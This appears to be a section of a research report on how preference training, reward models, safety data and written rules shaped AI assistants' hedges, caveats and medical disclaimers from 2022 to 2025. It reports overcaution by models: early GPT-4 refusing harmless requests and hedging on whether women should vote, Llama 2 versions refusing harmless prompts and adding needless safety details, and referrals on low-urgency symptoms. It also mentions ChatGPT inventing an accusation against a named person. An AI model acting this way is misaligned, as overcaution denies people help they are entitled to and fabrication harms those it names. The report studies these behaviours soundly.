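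The table includes a β of 0.02 because Ouyang and colleagues used that value for InstructGPT. At that setting, a 51% preference for answers with caveats would in theory be enough to put a caveat on most answers.

These figures assume that the preference is the same for every question, that answers with and without the caveat are otherwise equally good, and that the reward model learns the preference accurately. InstructGPT's reward model predicted raters' choices correctly about 72% of the time, so it could have missed or exaggerated a small preference. The figures also assume that training reaches the ideal result, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. The main version of InstructGPT also continued training on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, which would have pulled its wording back towards that text. The calculation therefore shows which way a preference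 pushes and why the push can be strong, but not how often a particular model will hedge.

If raters' preference for a caveat varies by topic, the model's habit of adding it will too. Suppose raters choose a reminder to see a doctor 57% of the time on medical questions but only 43% of the time on geography questions. With the same starting share and β at 0.05, the ideal model would add the reminder to 99% of medical answers and 0.1% of geography answers. The reminder would look selective but could still be a ritual caveat.

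The same process can unintentionally destroy a useful hedge. Suppose that 20% of a starting model's answers are wrong, and that it hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. It then hedges 20% of its answers overall, and 40% of those hedged answers are wrong, twice the overall rate. Now suppose raters can't tell which answers are wrong and prefer a hedge 57% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. With β at 0.05, ideal training produces a model that hedges 99% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. About 20% of hedged answers are now wrong, the same as for answers overall, so the hedge has lost nearly all its information.

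Raters often can't tell which answers are wrong. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's questions without knowing why those people had asked. In its November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the stage of training based on raters' judgments had "no source of truth".

### Longer answers

In the same announcement, OpenAI gave a different explanation for repeated wording. It said ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed this partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. OpenAI stated these causes as fact but gave no figures, and it did not mention hedges.

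If trainers did prefer longer answers, caveats could have spread without anyone liking them. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for every ten extra words. A 30-word reminder to consult a professional then adds 0.15 to the reward, and with β at 0.05, the share of answers that include it rises from 20% to 83%. Any other 30 words would add as much, but a general reminder fits almost any answer and is unlikely to be wrong.

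Chatbots other than ChatGPT also gave such reminders. *Llama 2 (2023)*, Meta's report on a family of models it released for others to use, prints five chatbots' answers to a request for a haircut that looks great on everybody. All five, including ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, recommended specific cuts and ended with advice to consult a stylist. ChatGPT's answer also opened with a statement that it was an AI language model and couldn't recommend specific haircuts. The comparison uses a single chosen prompt and can't show whether the reminders came from a preference for length, a preference for caution or the human writing the models first learned from.

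### Example answers and safety rules

A model can also learn caveats by imitating example answers, before raters compare any answers. OpenAI said that this kind of training misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the example knows. If the writer is unsure of a capital city that the model would get right, an example that begins "I'm not sure, but" teaches the model to hedge on a question it could answer. If the writer knows a fact that the model hasn't learned, the example teaches the model to sound certain when it is guessing. ChatGPT's trainers could also use model-written suggestions when they wrote their examples, so the examples may contain an earlier model's stock phrases.

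Meta's training provides clearer evidence that a model can learn caution from examples. *Llama 2* reports that Meta instructed writers of safe answers to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the potential risks to the user, and add further information if possible. After only a few thousand examples, the model was writing detailed safe answers that explained why a topic might be sensitive. The researchers observed this rather than counting it, but they did so before using raters' comparisons to teach safety.

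Safety rules can also require a caveat. Meta had people judge Llama 2-Chat's answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. One category, "unqualified advice", covered medical, financial and legal questions, including a plain question about how to find out whether one has cancer. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations in this category than in others, partly because its answers sometimes lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". This is the most direct evidence in these documents that a developer's standards favoured a ritual caveat, because such a disclaimer is equally true whether the advice is good or bad. The judgments were part of an evaluation, but Meta used the same categories when it collected training data.

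The way Meta calculated rewards could have strengthened the effect. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. When a prompt carried a safety tag, or an answer's safety score was very low, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score. In those cases, a caveat that made an answer safer but less useful would have raised its reward.

Another of Meta's methods produced vaguer answers. The researchers added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. They found that this sometimes made good answers less relevant, because the model fell back on generic concerns. For example, when asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because Republicans are "fat and lazy", the model without the added instruction said no and explained that the symbol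 came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the instruction, it objected to stereotyping and never explained the elephant. In one of the added instructions, Meta even told the model that, when in doubt, pointing out a problem with the question was better than saying "I don't know", which teaches a model to give a warning instead of admitting uncertainty.

Meta responded by keeping the new answer only when its safety reward model scored that answer higher than the original. This would have removed some vague answers, but not those the model scored higher.

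For the same report, Meta also trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, varying the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. The researchers asked each version for jokes for a comedy roast. The version with no safety data told jokes, and those with 1% and 10% of the data told jokes and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, the model objected and then offered milder jokes, and with 50% or more it refused. The researchers chose this example and did not count how often the versions added reminders. They did count refusals of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a Christmas crack recipe, and the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% as the amount of safety data increased. *Llama 2* acknowledges that the finished model sometimes responded with "too many safety details".

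### GPT-4: hedging as a safeguard and a problem

By 2023, OpenAI was using hedges deliberately. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, lists "hedging language within the model" among its existing measures against overreliance. OpenAI also instructed contractors to reward refusals of certain requests and appropriate answers to sensitive medical and legal questions.

According to the same report, an early version of GPT-4 refused harmless requests and hedged excessively after training on human preferences. Some versions tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. A hedge like that doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is reliable, and it presents a basic right as an open question.

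To correct the early model's caution, OpenAI supplemented raters' judgments with a reward based on GPT-4's classifications. GPT-4 sorted the answers of the model in training into written categories, such as a refusal in the desired style or a safe answer. On prompts known to be safe, OpenAI rewarded the model for not refusing. The company also rewrote some of the comparisons used to train the reward model and weighted the new signal to overcome the reward model's "undesired preferences". Developers can therefore override what a reward model has learned from raters. But the main target was refusals, and OpenAI did not report how much hedging remained, only that GPT-4 still tended to hedge.

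It then said that hedging could make overreliance worse. Some of its "early studies" suggested that people might come to trust the model because it seemed cautious, even though it did not always admit its limitations accurately. The company published no data from these studies, so outsiders can't judge them. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced overreliance, but the experiment was one short session, and trust in a cautious assistant might take longer to develop.

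OpenAI also warned that users "might grow less attentive" to hedges and refusals over time. This was only a prediction, but it fits the research on habituation to security warnings.

### Which routes remained after 2023

Training on human preferences still affected how confident models sounded in 2025, but *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that it tends to make them express too much confidence in their answers. This doesn't contradict the suspicion about InstructGPT, because its raters had been told to reward humility, and raters without that instruction may prefer a confident answer. The reward calculation shows that even a slight preference of that kind could quickly remove a hedge.

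Written rules also remained a possible source of hedging. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec still included guidance to express uncertainty, and developers can train models to follow such guidance with example answers, instructions to raters or automatic scoring. The detailed accounts of how caveats entered training cover models from 2022 and 2023, so they can't show how much each source contributes to hedging in the assistants of 2026.

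## What preference data and reward models reward

OpenAI suspected that raters had taught InstructGPT to hedge too much but never tested this. Other researchers have since examined which kinds of answers score higher in public preference data and with reward models. Answers with caveats mostly don't win more comparisons than similar answers without them, which is evidence against the idea that caveats please raters. Raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and stock advice to be careful makes little difference to ratings.

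### How often raters choose hedged answers

*Relying on the Unreliable*, which introduced the Marvin game, also looked for the source of models' confident wording in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Two were OpenAI's comparisons of answers and of summaries, one was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data (HH-RLHF), and one was synthetic. The researchers searched the chosen and rejected texts for phrases that express doubt or certainty.

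Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so about 47% of hedged texts were chosen, compared with the 50% expected from indifference. Preference training can amplify this slight dislike. In the idealised training described for InstructGPT, with β at 0.05, a 47% win rate would cut the share of answers with a hedge from 20% to about 2%.

Raters did not favour confident phrases (strengtheners) either. These appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain texts, which did not mention certainty, to both hedged texts and texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

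*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a program to identify differences between answers, rather than searching for phrases the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder reduced each difference to about four active features out of a possible 32. A language model then read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept only descriptions that also fitted other pairs. They then estimated how an answer's chance of being preferred varied with each feature when both answers were the same length.

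They did this separately for seven datasets, and six of them had features related to doubt or caution:

| Data | What the answer did more than its rival | Difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Used cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer | +8 |
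| PRISM | Asserted definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Expressed uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Used hedging and tentative language | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Made the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

A difference of 14 points means that the answer that hedged or deflected more won about 43% of the time, and its rival won about 57%. The smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

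PRISM is the main exception to raters' dislike of doubt. Its participants were encouraged to discuss their values and contested subjects such as abortion and religion, and they marked down answers that took a firm side. But they also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, and were 14 points less likely to choose an answer that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic. They seem to have wanted balanced, substantive answers rather than an assistant that doubted itself.

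Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so these figures mostly concern advice and opinion. The Reddit figure comes from votes on comments people wrote, so it shows what forum readers like, not how they respond to AI. In HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, which leaves most of what drove those raters' choices unexplained.

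### Stock warnings and "As an AI"

Reminders to consult a professional are closer to ritual caveats than "I'm not sure" is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured them in 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a project in which 1,396 people wrote opening messages, got answers from up to four models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared each person's scores for answers to the same message, so a generous rater or an easy request could not distort the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

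They measured twelve features of each answer and estimated how the score changed when one feature rose by a standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same message.

| Feature | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or AI-disclaimer language | −2.14 |

The caution phrases included "consult a", "seek professional advice", "not a substitute" and "it is important to note". The 95% interval for their effect runs from about −0.3 to 0.4 points on the 100-point scale, so on average they did not meaningfully please or annoy people. The researchers had chosen these phrases to represent safety, but participants did not rate their favourite answer as safer when it contained more of them than the other answers did. People who said safety was especially important to them did not clearly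 reward the phrases more either.

However, the list also includes words such as "risk", "harm" and "ethical", so an answer that explains investment risk would count as cautious. Such errors tend to pull an estimate towards zero and could hide a modest preference in either direction. Answers with caution phrases did slightly better when the participant's message was longer, which suggests that people may welcome them on some requests.

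Disclaimers about being an AI did worse. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "as an AI" and "I do not have personal opinions" together with refusals such as "I cannot provide", so the loss of 2.14 points may not hold for disclaimers alone. But in Movva and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, answers that avoided the phrase "As an AI" won 5 points more often. In the Tulu 3 data, a mixture that developers use to train open models, answers that identified the model as an AI or mentioned its capabilities or limitations won 20 points less often. So ChatGPT's early habit of repeating that it was a language model is unlikely to have come from raters like these preferring the phrase.

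### What reward models do with a hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested the OpenAssistant project's public reward model, which was trained on the same four datasets. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges.

The reward model scored plain openings 5.89 points higher than hedges. If that gap is read as log-odds, raters would choose the plain opening about 360 times for every time they chose the hedge, but their actual preference was much weaker. The mismatch arises partly because the reward model was trained on whole answers, while the test had it score fragments that never named a city. The order of the scores should therefore count for more than their size.

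Fein, Lamparth and colleagues ran a better test in March 2026, reported in *One Bias After Another*. They used complete answers and five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. They took questions from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and worded each answer in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Only the hedge differed, so any difference in score must come from the wording.

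By their standard, a good reward model should rank a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. But the reward models usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and often above hedged right ones. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the right answer gets the higher score, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged.

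| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | Same, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The DeBERTa model, the one *Relying on the Unreliable* had tested, has the smallest penalty in the table, but its accuracy on the mathematics questions was close to chance, so it had less to lose. The newer models identified right answers much more accurately and still penalised hedges more. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a widely used ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of comparisons on the multiple-choice mathematics questions.

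### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues found that they could remove most of this bias without retraining the reward model. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged **h** over many hedged answers, and again over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of **h** that lies along this direction:

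repaired **h** = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

Here **p** · **h** measures how strongly the hedging direction is present in the answer. The reward model scores the answer from the repaired list, which still contains most of the other information about the answer.

After the repair, hedging a right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, and slightly improved it in two. The repair did not harm the reward models' general ability. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test that includes safety, reasoning and chat, was 70.1% both before and after.

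After the repair, whether a reward model favoured direct or hedged answers depended on whether it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. When it had, it scored the direct form of the right answer higher than the hedged form in 56% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. When it had ranked them wrongly, it mostly scored the hedged form higher. Before the repair, most of the models scored the direct form higher almost every time, whether or not they ranked the answers correctly. The penalty for hedging had apparently obscured some useful information about which questions were hard.

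Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the repaired reward models, so it is unknown whether an assistant trained this way would hedge more, or in better places. Removing a penalty on hedging also does little to teach an assistant when to hedge, which calibration training aims to do.

### The change in models' wording

If preference training penalises doubt, models should express less of it afterwards. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared models from before and after this training, using prompts that mostly asked them to state how certain they were. OpenAI's original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, which had learned from example answers but not from a reward model, used more hedges than expressions of certainty. Text-davinci-003, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the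 same reversal, but their chat versions had been trained on both example answers and human preferences, so that comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

These results are dated, because all the models are from 2023 or earlier. Only six of nine models in use in 2023 produced significantly more strengtheners than hedges, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant leaned the other way. OpenAI had noticed excessive hedging in InstructGPT and an early GPT-4 after the same general kind of training, so the effect of that training must depend on what the raters have learned to reward.

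### AI judges

Developers and researchers also use language models in place of raters to compare pairs of answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether such judges can ignore a hedge and assess whether the answer is correct. All the judges in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked down answers that expressed confidence or doubt, and they marked down doubt more. The OpenAssistant reward model ranked answers in the same order, with plain answers first, then confident ones, then hedged ones. Replacing human raters with AI judges would therefore not have removed the bias.

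Later AI judges may agree that an answer sounds unsure but disagree about whether that makes it worse. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. They differed in how much each attribute counted towards their decision.

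Cao and colleagues found much less agreement about facts. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A judge that often can't tell which answer is right will probably have trouble rewarding doubt only where it is warranted.

### Why the audits do not fully agree

Some of the disagreement arises because the measures combine different kinds of wording. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues' feature covers both answers that say "I'm not sure" before replying usefully and answers that avoid the question, and raters may dislike only the second kind. PKU-SafeRLHF suggests that this difference matters, because definitive answers gained 9 points over answers that hedged or refused, but hedging and tentative language on its own did not lose. Chen and colleagues' lists contain refusals, AI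 disclaimers and safety words but not "I'm not sure", so their study can't show how people respond to ordinary hedges.

The requests also differ. Someone who asks what an AI thinks about abortion may welcome neutrality that would irritate them in an answer about a leaking tap. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the loss from refusal and disclaimer language was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in ordinary ones. Raters in HH-RLHF were 14 points less likely to choose an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request, but visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, were 31 points less likely to choose a refusal. A developer who mixes these datasets trains the model on conflicting preferences about caution.

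The comparisons of human choices don't show that the caveat itself caused an answer to lose, because a model may hedge when it knows little and then write a worse answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2023 models were right in 32% of answers with hedges and 53% of answers with strengtheners, so raters who rejected hedged answers may partly have been rejecting mistakes. The experiment by Fein and colleagues rules this out for reward models, but a similar test of human raters would need to show them identical answers with and without a caveat. Earlier work by Hosking and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, comes closer. It found that raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

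Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that is associated with raters' choices but doesn't cause them. A reward model may therefore learn to penalise hedging even if hedged answers lose only because they are usually worse in other ways.

The audits make it unlikely that raters in general reward doubt without being told to. They can't refute OpenAI's suspicion about InstructGPT, because its raters were told to reward humility.

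### Whether length could pay for a caveat

The PRISM ratings also give an idea of how much a caveat could raise an answer's rating just by making it longer. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.05 for caution phrases compares answers of the same length, where a caveat replaces something else. In practice, a model can add a caveat at the end without cutting anything.

The gain is smaller for longer answers because Chen and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation corresponds to an answer 65% longer, and that a 15-word reminder raises the score as much as any other 15 words. Adding the reminder to the median PRISM answer, which had 57 words, would raise its score by about 2.6 points, enough to offset one standard deviation more of refusal or AI-disclaimer language. Adding it to a 300-word answer would raise the score by about 0.5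 points.

| Original answer | Increase in length | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 57 words | 26% | 2.6 |
| 300 words | 5% | 0.5 |

These gains are probably overestimates. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length was 1.84 points per standard deviation instead of 5.56, which would reduce the gains to about 0.9 and 0.2. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. If they were rewarding extra information, a sentence that could follow any answer should produce a smaller gain than one about the question.

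Reward models may give padded answers higher scores, but this tendency has weakened in newer models. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at nearly three times the length, then compared them with wrong solutions of ordinary length. The older DeBERTa model scored the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was long. In the four newer models, lengthening the correct solution lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected, at least in mathematics. On more varied requests, Skywork-Llama-8B still tended to give longer answers higher scores, though the link was much weaker than in DeBERTa.

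A preference for length could therefore have helped stock reminders spread in 2022 and 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for assistants trained with newer reward models. It also explains hedges poorly in any period. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words to an answer, yet it lowered the accuracy of even the DeBERTa model, which strongly favoured length.

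## The decline of medical disclaimers, 2022 to 2025

If raters mark down answers that include "as an AI", the phrase should become rarer as companies train new models. Medical answers are a demanding test of this prediction because companies have good reasons to keep disclaimers in them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found a disclaimer in 26.3% of a 2022 model's answers to medical questions and in 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. They counted only disclaimers, not advice to see a doctor, which remained common.

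### What the researchers counted

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 questions that people often search for online, 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times. They accessed the models directly through software, so they did not see the notices that chat websites add around an answer.

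In the study, an answer counted as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional, with phrases such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count, because it doesn't explicitly describe the model's limitations.

| Year of release | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Rates reported for individual models |
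|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The years are those in which companies released the models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, which the researchers tested in 2025. Their estimate of a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year is based on only four yearly averages.

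The 2024 average of 7.5% is also misleading. If that year's nine models counted equally, the three in the table account for almost all of it, and the other six, including GPT-4o and all three DeepSeek models, must have averaged close to zero. Without Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average would be about 1.3%. Disclaimers had therefore almost disappeared from the other 2024 models, earlier than the yearly averages suggest.

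Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 medical images with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models gave almost none, which would put the average for the four at about 10%.

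### Advice to see a doctor

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) also counted referrals. In July 2025, the researchers gave each of four models 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

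Three of the models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, were also in the earlier study. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in that study, but 89% of its answers to these patients told them outright to see a professional, sometimes urgently. The studies used different questions, which may explain part of the difference. What each study counted clearly matters a great deal too, because models had mostly stopped saying that they were not doctors but still told people to see one.

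The referrals also contained some information, because all four models gave stronger referrals for messages that a doctor and a psychologist had classed as more urgent. GPT-4o rated most of the answers, and its agreement with two doctors who rated a sample ranged from moderate to substantial, so the percentages are approximate.

For low-urgency messages, though, the referrals look more like ritual caveats. Human raters thought online advice was enough for these messages, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still most often gave an unconditional recommendation to see a professional. People who follow this advice may make unnecessary appointments, and those who learn to ignore it may also ignore it when their symptoms are serious. DeepSeek V3 more often advised seeing a doctor only if the problem persisted, which gives the patient a way to decide.

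### How much the question matters

Other counts show that disclaimer rates depend heavily on what people ask and how. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, against 76.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 60.0% for Claude. Sharma and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's rates on medical images fell to 2% or less by late 2024. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* used questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. One prompt style produced cautions in only 1.3% of GPT-4o's answers, while another produced them in about 70% of answers from all three models tested.

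ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, all from 2025, are among the newest models with published disclaimer counts. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of ten models' written answers about low back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions included an image, the overall rate was 28%, and these three models gave no disclaimers. Each model answered only five image questions, so a rate of zero is weak evidence about any one of them. The contrast is still worrying, because the study also found the models less dependable at reading images than at answering in words. No published count appears to cover models released in 2026.

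The 0.97% rate comes from one set of search questions and a narrow definition of a disclaimer, so it does not mean that medical caution has almost disappeared from AI answers.

### Why "I am an AI" became rare

Sharma and colleagues could not see how companies had trained the models, so they could not establish what caused the decline. In the PRISM ratings of AI answers, refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered an answer's score, while stock advice to consult a professional made almost no difference. Training on similar ratings would remove the refusals and "as an AI" phrases but leave the stock advice, which is roughly what happened. This is only circumstantial evidence, since the PRISM participants did not provide the ratings used to train these models.

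Company policy is consistent with this decline. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to avoid excessive hedging, disclaimers and reminders that they are AI, because these waste time and users may find them condescending. The same document also required a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial advice. A model could meet this requirement by saying it was not a professional, recommending one, or both.

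The document gives the example of someone who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains the likely cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. It includes no statement that the model is not a doctor, so Sharma and colleagues would have counted no disclaimer. OpenAI also listed a reply beginning "I am not a therapist" as a violation when the user is considering suicide. A model could therefore follow OpenAI's rules and still score zero in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

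OpenAI also gave a general rule that a model should express doubt when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The company ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this rule, a routine caveat belongs in an answer only if the user would otherwise forget something that matters.

The October 2025 rules can't have caused a decline that researchers measured six months earlier, although OpenAI may have trained models on similar rules before then. Models also don't always follow written rules. In OpenAI's own evaluation, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time.

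OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026, announcing a new structure built on five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The 2025 wording on needless disclaimers was part of the guidance on style and length, so it may no longer apply. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so a sharp return to disclaimers is unlikely.

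Disclaimers may also have declined because models became more accurate. Among the models that read images, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models differed from older ones in many ways besides accuracy, so this correlation can't show that accuracy was the reason. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version. A drop that fast seems more likely to come from changes in training or instructions than from gradual improvement at reading scans.

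Companies may also have dropped disclaimers to compete for users. Sharma and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation and engagement may take priority over caution in models, but they have no direct evidence for this. Competition did not force companies to remove disclaimers, since Google competed for the same users and kept them on most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about chest X-rays.

### Did the disclaimers protect anyone?

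Sharma and colleagues call the decline a danger to patients. They argue that people may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's opinion, then delay treatment or treat themselves wrongly. Emergencies worry them most. In their view, even a very accurate model needs disclaimers because it is no substitute for professional care. They want companies to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case, the possible harm and the chance that the user will misunderstand.

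The opposing case is that the old disclaimers were mostly uninformative. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that used them most, put them on 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% about emergencies and 0.3% about medication safety. The question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is about medication safety, so someone who asked GPT-3.5 Turbo would almost never have seen a disclaimer, even though a warning might help people avoid a dangerous drug combination.

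*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers marked dangerous answers. For each of ten invented eye emergencies, it compared how often the answers were potentially harmful with how often they carried a disclaimer. The two rates had almost no linear correlation for DeepSeek R1, so users would have learned very little about risk from its disclaimers, although ten cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

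The disclaimers on images were somewhat more informative. Models gave them more often when the image showed signs of pneumonia or cancer. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. A disclaimer could therefore have alerted a patient that the case was serious, though not that the answer was wrong. If companies put a disclaimer in every medical answer, patients could no longer learn this from its presence. They could learn it only from changes in the wording, if they read closely enough to notice them.

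Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but did not measure reliance. No patient read the answers or made a decision, so the counts cannot settle the argument for either side. Trials of "can make mistakes" notices have found weak or mixed effects on decisions, so removing "I am an AI" probably changed little for most users. But those trials tested different wording, and none followed ill people deciding whether to seek care. Even a small effect could matter because so many people ask chatbots about their health.

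### Caveats for courts and regulators

A disclaimer that does nothing for users may still help the company if someone sues. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors. The journalist who received the false statement doubted it and soon established that it was untrue.

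In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer had relied on what the airline's chatbot told him. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

The cases come from different countries and areas of law, but the contrast makes sense. Walters complained about what a reader might believe about him, so it mattered that the reader had reason to doubt the output. Moffatt asked a company's chatbot about the company's own policy and could reasonably expect a correct answer. A general warning is less persuasive when a business offers the chatbot as its source of information and the customer pays for the mistake.

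Warnings can also leave responsibility with the user. Blanchard and colleagues cite courts in the United States and Canada that have penalised lawyers for filing citations invented by AI. The courts treated these filings as failures to check, not as excusable errors by a tool. By mid-May 2026, a public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving material invented by AI. Lawyers have a professional duty and strong reasons to check their sources, yet false citations keep reaching court. This suggests that knowing about the risk is often not enough to make people check.

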